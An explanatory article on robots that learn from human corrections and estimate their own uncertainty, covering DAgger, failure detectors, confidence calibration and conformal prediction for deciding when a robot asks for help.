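# Uncertainty-aware robots that learn from people, and the risks of relying on them

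## How a deployed robot learns from the people around it

Many robots now run on a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into actions. In recent systems the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes in images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs actions. Engineers train the policy before the robot reaches its users, mostly on recordings of people doing the work, but no set of recordings covers every situation the robot will meet. Some robots therefore have extra software that estimates how uncertain they are. When the estimate is high, the robot asks a person for help and later learns from what that person said or did. This *helper* may be the owner, a bystander or a paid remote operator.

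### Once around the loop

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built the complete cycle on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a green cup into one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty". A user might say only "move the cup to a bin".

The policy takes the current state from the cameras and joint sensors and proposes ten ways to continue. A world model (a network that predicts what the cameras would see next) simulates each proposal, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. Another vision-language model scores these sentences, plus the option "none of the above", against the instruction. Conformal prediction, which uses past labelled cases to set a cut-off score, then removes the options that score too low.

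If one outcome remains, the arm carries it out. If both bins remain, the robot asks which one the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably can't do the job, and the robot asks a person to take over the arm with a hand controller.

The answer changes only the instruction for the current task, while the takeover, or *correction*, goes into a store of training data. Yuan and colleagues freeze the original policy and train a small second network on the difference between what the person did and what the policy would have done. Since the robot now behaves differently, they also recompute the cut-off before redeploying the robot. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add that somebody has to validate the newly trained network before releasing it, a step that matters more for a fleet than for one arm in a laboratory.

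### Why copying people breaks down

*Imitation learning* means learning from recordings of people. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, training adjusts the network to predict the person's action from the camera images taken at that moment.

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, which can lead to more mistakes. This is called *compounding error*. For example, if the gripper arrives two centimetres too far to the left, it is in a position the demonstrators never reached. The recordings don't show how to get back from there, so the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse.

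*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bounds. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from the expert in situations the expert visited. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The total cost under behaviour cloning can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, roughly because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is also the highest total cost possible over 100 steps. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a policy that copies the expert 99% of the time will fail throughout the task.

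A milder example in the same paper involves predicting a sequence in which each output becomes the next input. With a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors did not lead to further errors.

More recorded demonstrations may not help a robot learn. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a human player's laps. It kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning algorithm, the trained program kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of jumping from right against one.

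### DAgger

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice on situations the learner itself reaches. The method trains a policy on demonstrations, lets it drive, and records what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches. It then adds those records to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the combined data, and repeats the process. In the kart game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error.

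If a policy has error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1 and the same figures as before, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 100 before. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because 1% error is harder to achieve in situations the robot reaches by mistake than on the expert's path.

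The smaller number also rests on several assumptions:

- An expert labels the states the robot reaches, and the theory takes whatever the expert does as the standard to match.
- Mistakes are recoverable. The expert can pick up a cup from the wrong bin but cannot undo a broken glass. Where one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u grows towards T and the quadratic bound returns.
- The network is capable of low error on all the collected states at once.
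- The training procedure is "no-regret": over many rounds, its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly with u × T.

Theorists have since disagreed about how much of the gap is real. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can also keep the growth in error linear. This requires a deterministic expert that the network can represent exactly, one policy shared across all time steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under those conditions, interaction with the expert brings no general improvement without further assumptions about the policies.

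Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that this kind of analysis requires a form of accuracy that nobody can reach when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are. They construct stable control systems in which any smooth, deterministic copying policy makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also avoid it, and diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise) at least reduce it. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only by watching the expert can avoid exponentially growing errors in the worst case.

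These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' own simulated walker, which has continuous controls, got no worse over longer runs. The argument for collecting corrections still holds for physical robots, but "100 against 1" is not a forecast.

### Who starts the help

DAgger is hard for the expert because, in its simplest form, the person must supply the right action while the robot does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer well only when they can feel their input take effect. If control switches quickly back and forth between the person and the policy, the steering seems to lag and people change how they drive.

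In Kelly and colleagues' *human-gated* version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, and the person then takes over until it is safe again. Only these recoveries are added to the training data. On a simulated road with parked cars to weave between, this method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became erratic in later rounds as the policy got more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels had deteriorated, though they did not test this directly.

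Human-gated help requires someone to watch the robot constantly. Kelly and colleagues themselves rule it out wherever the person cannot quickly spot danger and react. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) addresses a related weakness, late takeovers, which an earlier method for learning from interventions did not account for.

With *robot-gated* help, the robot decides when to call a person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) expresses the helper's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of handovers, L the time lost in switching over and back, and I the length of a takeover. Robot-gating reduces this burden only if the robot calls at the right moments. A common trigger is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of policies trained on different samples of the same data. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a situation is unfamiliar,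 but it can miss familiar situations that are delicate, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore adds an estimate of the chance of failure.

A robot with a bad trigger for requesting help can need more human input than one that leaves a person to decide when to take over. On the cup task, Yuan and colleagues found that the share of time steps needing human input was 0.16 with ensemble disagreement as the trigger, 0.10 with human-gated takeover and 0.06 with their own system, counting each spoken question as a single step. The human-gated figure leaves out the hours people spend watching the robot, which are most of the effort that method requires. In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, Zhao (2026) found that robot uncertainty and people's judgments of when to step in agree only partly.

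### What the robot is unsure about

What kind of help is useful depends on why the robot is unsure. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that robotics papers treat the three terms in their title as interchangeable, and they distinguish the cases with household examples. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples. If the robot is told to "pick up the toy car from under the table" but the car is out of view, it lacks knowledge, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. When the robot is on its way to another room, people move about unpredictably, and uncertainty from this kind of chance is called *aleatoric*.

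| Source of uncertainty | A question | A correction | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Settles it, if the answer is right | Shows the choice, at greater effort | Helps little: past data seldom reveal what this person wants now |
| Unfamiliar situation | Helps if the person knows the missing fact | Completes the task and supplies an example for retraining | Reduces it, if the data cover such situations |
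| Chance in the world | Does not reduce it | May rescue this attempt; the next is as uncertain | Does not reduce it |

Some cases need none of these. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues would have the robot move and look. What counts as chance is also less fixed than the table suggests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which no amount of data lets a model predict with better than 50% accuracy, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can shrink what had looked like randomness. A second camera covering the corridor would let the robot predict some events that would otherwise surprise it.

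A robot that misjudges its uncertainty will respond in the wrong way. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who asks for a block in "my dominant-hand side hole" when all ten of the policy's proposals use the right-hand hole. A naive check approves that hole without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. The opposite error is also possible. There are several good ways to grip a cup, so a policy's proposals can vary widely when nothing is wrong, and a robot that asks for help because of that variation does so unnecessarily.

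### What the loop takes on trust

Learning from people works only if the robot detects when it is uncertain, the helper's input is correct, and learning from that input does no harm elsewhere.

Without special care, a robot often fails to notice when it needs help. On the cup task, Yuan and colleagues tested an earlier system with uncalibrated confidence scores, meaning that its stated confidence did not necessarily match how often it was right. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, it chose an action that failed 8 times and never correctly asked for help. Those eight were *silent failures*, which the robot did not flag.

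Lopes and Montesano (2014) observe in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that classical work on learning by asking questions assumed an unbiased and consistent oracle, while real people are biased and inconsistent. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the user's answer replaces the original instruction, so if the user names the wrong bin, the robot can then use that bin with full confidence. A mistaken correction has a longer-lasting effect because it enters the training data. Hoque and colleagues also point out that people's advice may be unreliable in situations they would never have got into themselves, which are the situations DAgger asks about.

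Retraining can also damage abilities the robot already had. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, robots using the human-gated and ensemble methods struggled to learn from corrections while keeping their original abilities. The researchers' own system did better, and its successes on the cup task rose from 30 to 34 of 40 trials, but silent failures rose too. Before retraining, six trials ended in a justified request for help and three in silent failure. Afterwards, none ended in a request and six ended in silent failure. The three extra silent failures could easily be luck, but in all six cases the user would have had no warning.

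## Measuring how likely the robot is to fail

A robot can ask for help before a silent failure only if its software computes a number that changes when the task is going badly. The number may be a confidence, which estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed, or a failure score, where higher is worse. Researchers have five main ways of computing it, and each misses some kinds of failure.

### Where the number comes from

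The estimate that takes the least extra computation uses the policy's own *action-token probabilities*. Some VLAs write out each movement as a few tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA, an openly available model, produces seven tokens per step, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. The network assigns a probability to every token it could choose, and a common confidence score is the average probability of the seven it picks. This average can hide one doubtful choice, since six tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.30 still average 0.86. The network learned to predict a demonstrator's next movement, not whether the task will succeed, so the probabilities can stay high after a bottle has fallen over.

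Many newer policies generate movements from random noise and have no tokens. Running such a policy several times on the same camera images gives several movements, and their variance measures the *spread among sampled actions*. High spread doesn't necessarily mean the robot is likely to fail, because a policy that has learned to grip a cup by either the handle or the rim will produce some samples of each. Low spread doesn't rule out failure either, because a policy can consistently reach for the wrong cup.

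*Disagreement among trained copies* of the policy goes some way towards fixing this. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, start from a standard formula:

disagreement = H(pooled predictions of all copies) − average H(predictions of each copy)

Here H is entropy, a measure of spread that equals 1 bit for a fifty-fifty choice and 0 when the choice is certain. Suppose two copies each choose the handle half the time and the rim half the time. The pooled entropy and each copy's own entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. Now suppose one copy always chooses the handle and the other always the rim. The pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but each copy's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. That suggests a gap in what the copies learned, which more data might close. Disagreement measures this missing knowledge,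 which is related to failure but isn't the same thing, because both grips may still work.

Entropy is hard to compute for continuous movements, so Römer and colleagues measure how much copies of a policy disagree while computing a movement. Their policies are *flow-based*, meaning that each starts from noise and reaches a movement in ten small steps, using a velocity the network supplies at each step. The method follows one copy's path and computes how differently another copy would move from the same points. It squares each difference, weights it by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the finished movement, and adds the results to get a score. They prove that for exact flows this score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For large policies, the copies come from fine-tuning one base model on the same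 recordings in different orders. They can therefore share a mistake, in which case the score stays low.

A score for *distance from familiar data* needs only recordings of successes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions under the name FAIL-Detect. In one, a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data. It copies badly in unfamiliar situations, so the size of its error is used as the score.

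*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scores how unfamiliar a situation is. It labels every moment of the successful demonstrations with a random string of +1s and −1s, and trains a network to predict the strings. If a situation occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of its n random strings, and the mean squared size of that average is about 1/n. A situation that occurs once scores about 1, and one that occurs 100 times scores about 0.01. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after it. Scores of this kind are prone to false alarms over harmless novelty, such as unfamiliar fruit in the background.

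Finally, engineers can train a *separate failure detector* on past successes and failures. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the internal state of a VLA's last layer into a network of only one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. Each training attempt is labeled as a whole, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong, but the correct early movements of a failed attempt also count as failure. The detector also needs many failures to learn from, and collecting them on a physical robot takes time and sometimes damages hardware.

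In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) also diagnose the cause of a failure. They split the robot's internal state into features that each track one thing, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "closing next" is active while "near the bowl" is not, the software attributes the failure to deciding to close the gripper too early, not to a poor estimate of where the bowl is.

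### Calibration and discrimination

Let C be the confidence that the robot states, and let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The robot's confidence is *calibrated* if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

A robot should succeed at 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Researchers can't check this at every confidence level with a finite number of trials, so they group trials with similar confidence. For each group, they find the gap between average confidence and success rate. They then average these gaps, weighting each by the group's size, to get the *expected calibration error*.

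Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those (70%) succeed. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of those (55%) succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the attempts gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence score separates failures from successes. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example robot's AUROC is only 0.58 because half its failures came with 0.9 confidence.

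Calibration error is easy to fix without improving discrimination. Replacing confidence values of 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.55 reduces the error to zero but leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged. A robot that gives every attempt a confidence of 0.64, its overall success rate, also has zero calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which attempt needs help.

| What the robot states | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
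|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.225 |
| 0.64 every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.230 |

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, falls when either calibration or discrimination improves. On simulated tasks, Huang and colleagues found that always predicting the past success rate gave a calibration error of 0.017, lower than the 0.062 of their own method. But that constant prediction had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at telling successes from failures, while their method reached 0.88.

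All these measures depend on someone recording the outcomes correctly. Suppose a person marks 6 of the 18 failures in the 0.9 group as successes. The group's success rate then appears to be 0.8 instead of 0.7, and an engineer who recalibrates from those records will set the robot's confidence to 0.8, which is still too high.

### How good are a policy's own probabilities?

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four token-based VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Counting some compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 trials each. They measured each model's confidence before the robot's first movement, when a warning would be most useful.

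Calibration varied widely. OpenVLA's calibration error was 0.06 on a suite where it succeeded 88% of the time, and 0.38 on the suite of long tasks, where it succeeded 53% of the time. Another model, UniVLA, succeeded in 97% of trials on one suite but still had an error of 0.16. At that success rate, an error that large must be mostly underconfidence, which would tend to make a robot call for help it didn't need.

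The robot's confidence became more reliable until about halfway through the task, then its reliability levelled off or fell. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the policy gains information at first, but late in a failed attempt it can assign high confidence to its next movement when the task can no longer succeed. In one run with a wine bottle, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot knocked the bottle over. A simple rule could have stopped the robot in time, but it would have interrupted another run that succeeded. The percentages also can only be calculated afterwards, because the length of an attempt isn't known until it ends.

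One of the two methods tested for improving calibration is the *prompt ensemble*, which rewrites the instruction 20 ways ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and averages the resulting confidences. The robot still acts on the original wording. For OpenVLA, this cut calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on one suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another. The gains for other models were small, and MolmoAct's error rose slightly. Brier scores barely changed, so the averaging improved calibration more than it helped tell failures from successes. The rewordings should not have changed the movement, but on the three suites only 10% to 43% of them produced the same complete first arm movement from OpenVLA as the original instruction. Most of the differences were small.

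The other repair extends *Platt scaling*, which passes the confidence c through an S-shaped curve, σ(αc + β), with α and β fitted to past outcomes. A single curve for the overall score cannot correct a policy that is overconfident about the gripper and underconfident about turning the wrist. *Action-wise* Platt scaling fits a separate curve for each of the seven action dimensions and averages the results. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and the separate curves consistently beat a single one, by almost 20% in some cases. The fitting used about 100 trials with known outcomes, which is feasible for one task in a laboratory but would be a lot to ask of a household.

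Neither repair changes what the policy learned. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) instead retrained OpenVLA so that its token probabilities would reflect success. Each of the 11,378 training pairs matched a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, about the same fraction of the way through. Training pushed the confidence in the successful moment at least 0.2 above the confidence in the failed one.

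Before this training, OpenVLA's confidence ranked failures slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45 on 100 held-out test set-ups. With only 42 failures, that is too close to 0.5 to show that confidence tended to be higher when the robot failed, but it was clearly of little use for predicting failure. *SAFE* reports similar results on the same suite of long tasks, where scores from OpenVLA's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54 on tasks kept out of training.

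After training, the AUROC averaged 0.74 over three runs. The change in scoring method explains little of the gain, because the AUROC also rose, from 0.45 to 0.73, with the original way of summarising the tokens. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, with the three runs at 58, 54 and 53 out of 100. Godwin suggests that lowering confidence across failed attempts may have discouraged some correct movements, but has not tested this.

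A much simpler method may do as well. A *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the unmodified policy's internal state, scored 0.64 and left task success at 58%. CalVLA scored 0.096 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.20 for the difference, so the comparison is inconclusive. On the 50 set-ups that Godwin used to choose between versions, the probe scored higher, at 0.70 against CalVLA's 0.63. Until a larger test shows a clear difference, the probe is the safer choice for a robot that people rely on, because it cannot make the policy worse.

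### Scores that don't need tokens

*SAFE* compared most kinds of signal on the same simulated tasks, using OpenVLA and versions of π0, a VLA that generates continuous movements. These are AUROC figures for tasks that the detectors had not met in training:

| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |
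| Spread among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Distance from past successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE's trained detector (simplest version) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The trained detector did best on average, but simple distance did better on π0-FAST, and the spread of actions did better on π0. Drawing ten samples made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower and π0 1.5 times slower on the test computer, whereas the detector took less than a millisecond.

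The comparison leaves out disagreement between copies. Römer and colleagues tested this measure on three other policies and ten long LIBERO tasks, checking whether disagreement about the opening scene was higher for tasks on which the policy did badly. They call this "calibration", but they measure a rank correlation, which is closer to discrimination. The correlation was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for the three policies (1 would be a perfect ordering). For the entropy of sampled actions, it was 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29, which supports the argument about the cup that spread alone is a poor guide to what a policy doesn't know.

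They also made five versions of each instruction that departed further and further from the original, whereas Zollo and Zemel kept the meaning and averaged out the effect of the wording. The aim was to see whether uncertainty rose as success fell. Velocity disagreement followed the drop in success more steadily than the other scores did, so it can detect problems caused by the instruction alone. The test covered only one policy.

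Römer and colleagues gave a physical robot arm three tasks, such as putting a toy brick in a drawer, and added unfamiliar background objects. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy was 73% with two copies of the policy and 78% with four. Four copies added 251 milliseconds to each round of planning, about two and a half times the normal duration. A faster version, which slightly perturbs one policy's weights to imitate a second copy, reached 68% and added 29 milliseconds.

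Velocity disagreement averaged 72% across simulation and hardware, against 64% for the best FAIL-Detect score. Most of the difference came from how the two handled harmless novelty. Velocity disagreement raised no alarm in 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% for the FAIL-Detect score.

Huang and colleagues' real-robot results are weaker than their simulations. They ran 151 attempts at three tasks, after turning the coin-flip score into a probability with Platt scaling:

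| Task | Successes | Brier score | Brier score for stating the task's success rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Toy duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The paper concludes that the confidence remains informative on physical robots. But always giving the task's actual success rate as the confidence would have scored as well or better on every task. That comparison is a little unfair to the method, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance. Still, on the towel task, even answering "50%" every time would have been more accurate. The confidence may still have ranked these attempts usefully, but the paper does not report AUROC for them.

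### How much warning the person gets

A helper needs an alarm before the glass falls, and preferably a few seconds before. Very few real-robot studies measure that interval.

*SAFE* tested its detector on one physical arm across 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, and the detector had the highest AUROC of the methods compared. The paper illustrates two of the failed attempts. In one, the alarm came after the arm had frozen, and in the other, it came after the object had slipped from the gripper. In simulation, a comparison with failure times marked by people suggests that some alarms came before the failure, but *SAFE* says only that detection was "potentially before the failure happens".

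Xu and colleagues' hardware tests included folding a towel while a person pulled it away, and wiping up a spill with a towel of an unfamiliar colour. In their example of a rising score, the fold has already gone wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explicitly acknowledges the same limit in its monitor, Sentinel, which aims to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them. Sentinel compares successive plans to detect erratic movement, and uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot has stopped making progress.

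Ahmed and colleagues also train their alarm on failures that are already under way. They use only the frames of a failed attempt that come after the robot has dropped the object for the last time or has fallen behind the successful attempts, whichever happens first. The alarm sounds once its score has stayed above a threshold for several frames in a row. This prevents a single noisy frame from setting it off but delays the alarm slightly. The method reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one VLA, but AUROC measures how well the score ranks failures above successes, not how early it rises.

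Even the monitors' accuracy may depend less on camera data than it seems. In most tests, a successful attempt stops when the task is done, while a failed one runs until a time limit. A timer that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps will therefore catch the failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a timer, which uses no sensor data, on the same tasks as published monitors. On four of five tasks, it matched or beat FIPER, a monitor that combines how unfamiliar the observations are with how much the planned actions vary. On one of those four, pushing a T-shaped block, the timer's balanced accuracy was 97% and FIPER's was 71%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the timer scored 90%, compared with 75% to 85% for versions of Sentinel's plan comparison, although that test had only 20 attempts.

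To confirm the cause, they ran 816 new simulated episodes with another policy and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when every episode ran for the same time and 97% when episodes stopped at success.

One remedy is to compare only attempts that are still running at the same step, since a clock cannot distinguish between them. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data. Another remedy is to give more credit to early alarms, and on that measure the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. Römer and colleagues also report a measure of this kind, which lowers their real-robot score from 73% to 58%, though it measures lateness from the start of the task rather than from the failure.

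Pooling several tasks creates a different shortcut, because a detector can score well by recognising which tasks usually fail. *SAFE*'s published simulation data include ten tasks of varying difficulty. Li and colleagues predicted failure in these data using only each task's past failure rate, and got an AUROC of 0.84. Knowing that a robot is bad at folding towels may be useful to its owner, but it doesn't warn them that a particular fold is going wrong. *SAFE*'s tests on unseen tasks rule out memorised failure rates, though a detector might still recognise a hard task from its appearance. Li and colleagues did not rerun *SAFE*'s trained detectors.

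In 1,248 simulated episodes of two tasks, adding camera images to a monitor that already had the elapsed time and the robot's own positions and movements raised its AUROC by only 0.0035. The researchers had set 0.02 in advance as a worthwhile gain.

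## Setting the threshold at which the robot asks for help

A robot that computes a confidence score still needs a cut-off for deciding when to ask for help. An engineer could pick one by hand, say 0.5, but if the confidence is badly calibrated, the engineer can't tell how many mistakes the robot will make with that cut-off. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set the cut-off so that the robot rules out the right option no more often than the engineer allows. For a robot choosing between listed options, such as two bowls, the confidence is the probability its model assigns to each option, not the chance that the whole attempt will succeed.

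### Conformal prediction step by step

Let ε be the error rate that the engineer will accept, such as 0.1 for 10%.

1. Collect N cases like those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Run the model on every case. Score the case as 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
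4. In a new case, keep every option for which 1 minus its confidence is at most q. The options that remain are the *prediction set*.

With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest of the 19 scores sets the threshold. If that score is 0.79, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.21.

The right option in the new case also has a score, although the robot doesn't know which option that is. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the right option's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right option passes the threshold. So *coverage*, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right option, is 90% on average, or possibly higher if some scores are tied.

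This argument assumes nothing about the model, but it requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It also requires enough cases. With N = 8, the position would be 9, but there are only 8 cases, so the robot would have to keep every option.

### One option left, or several

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns this procedure into a rule for robots, called KnowNo. A large language model receives the user's instruction and a written list of the objects in view, and proposes four different next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, and has the model pick a letter from A to E. The probabilities the model assigns to the five letters are the confidences.

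Using letters avoids the problem that longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities, however good they are. Ren and colleagues also tried calibrating on the probabilities of whole sentences. For instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the prediction sets then held 4.06 options on average and the robot asked for help every time, compared with 2.17 options and 79% of the time with letters.

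If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks the user to choose. In Ren and colleagues' example, the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model assigns a confidence of 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.41 to microwaving the metal one, and 0.08 and 0.03 to two options that put a bowl in a bin. Only the microwave options exceed the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" Without the rule, it would have chosen between them based on a difference of 0.03, and a metal bowl in a microwave can start a fire. If the confidences had been 0.70 and 0.15, the robot would have microwaved the plastic bowl without asking.

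If the right option is missing from the question, the user stops the robot, and the attempt counts as a failure. If the set includes "an option not listed here" and that option is correct, the user tells the robot what to do instead.

### Tasks with several steps

The ranking argument doesn't hold if engineers treat each step of a task as a separate case, because what the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did at the first two. A 90% target at each step would also be too low, because all three steps would go right only 73% of the time if errors were independent.

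Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the step where the right option got the lowest confidence. If the right options in a three-step task got confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.60, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The engineer ranks the scores of N whole tasks as before, and the robot applies the resulting threshold at every step. If the right option passes the threshold at the lowest-confidence step, the right options at the other steps pass too, so the set contains the right option at every step in at least 1 − ε of tasks.

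The calibration tasks cover only situations reached through correct steps, not those a robot reaches by mistake. The guarantee still holds, because a task with a wrong step already counts as a failure. A more practical drawback is that the hardest step sets the threshold for every step, so the robot may ask needless questions at easy ones.

Scoring by the weakest step accounts for dependence between steps within a task, but not for dependence between tasks. Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a household in which this week's requests resemble last week's more than last year's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the assumption is less plausible in sequential settings. Some later methods adjust the threshold during use for this reason.

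Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when the user wants a soda and either the Coke or the Sprite will do. Ren and colleagues score each such case by the acceptable option with the highest confidence, so the set needs to contain only one of them. Yuan and colleagues, whose robot arm sorted cups into bins, use the acceptable option with the lowest confidence, so the set should contain them all. This suits instructions like "move the cup to a bin", where the person who labels the data would accept either bin but the user may have one in mind. With Ren and colleagues' score, a robot could meet its target by picking a bin without asking.

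### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues used 400 cases to calibrate the threshold in each experiment. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials for each type of instruction. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The robot asked for help in 18% of trials when the instructions used odd names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when they left the exact position open ("next to the green bowl").

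Ren and colleagues' most informative comparison is between KnowNo and Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total probability exceeds 1 − ε. Simple Set uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but assumes they are accurate. At some success levels, KnowNo needed as much as 24% less help, with the largest reductions on the most ambiguous instructions. Another method ran the model 20 times with different examples in its prompt and counted how often it chose each option. This did well at modest targets, but it needed 20 times the computation, and sometimes the right option never came up. A third method had the model state whether it was certain, which worked well at some success levels but didn't let the user choose the error rate.

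They then tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, though the model was told only some of them. The other did kitchen errands, such as putting a drink in a drawer. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods differ mainly in how much help they ask for.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
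|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | – |

The robot clearly did better when it could ask for help, and the calibrated threshold reduced the number of questions. But it still asked at least one question in 92% of sorting jobs and got one job in four wrong, so an owner may prefer to sort the food by hand. The researchers deliberately used many ambiguous instructions in these tests, so the rates don't show how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home.

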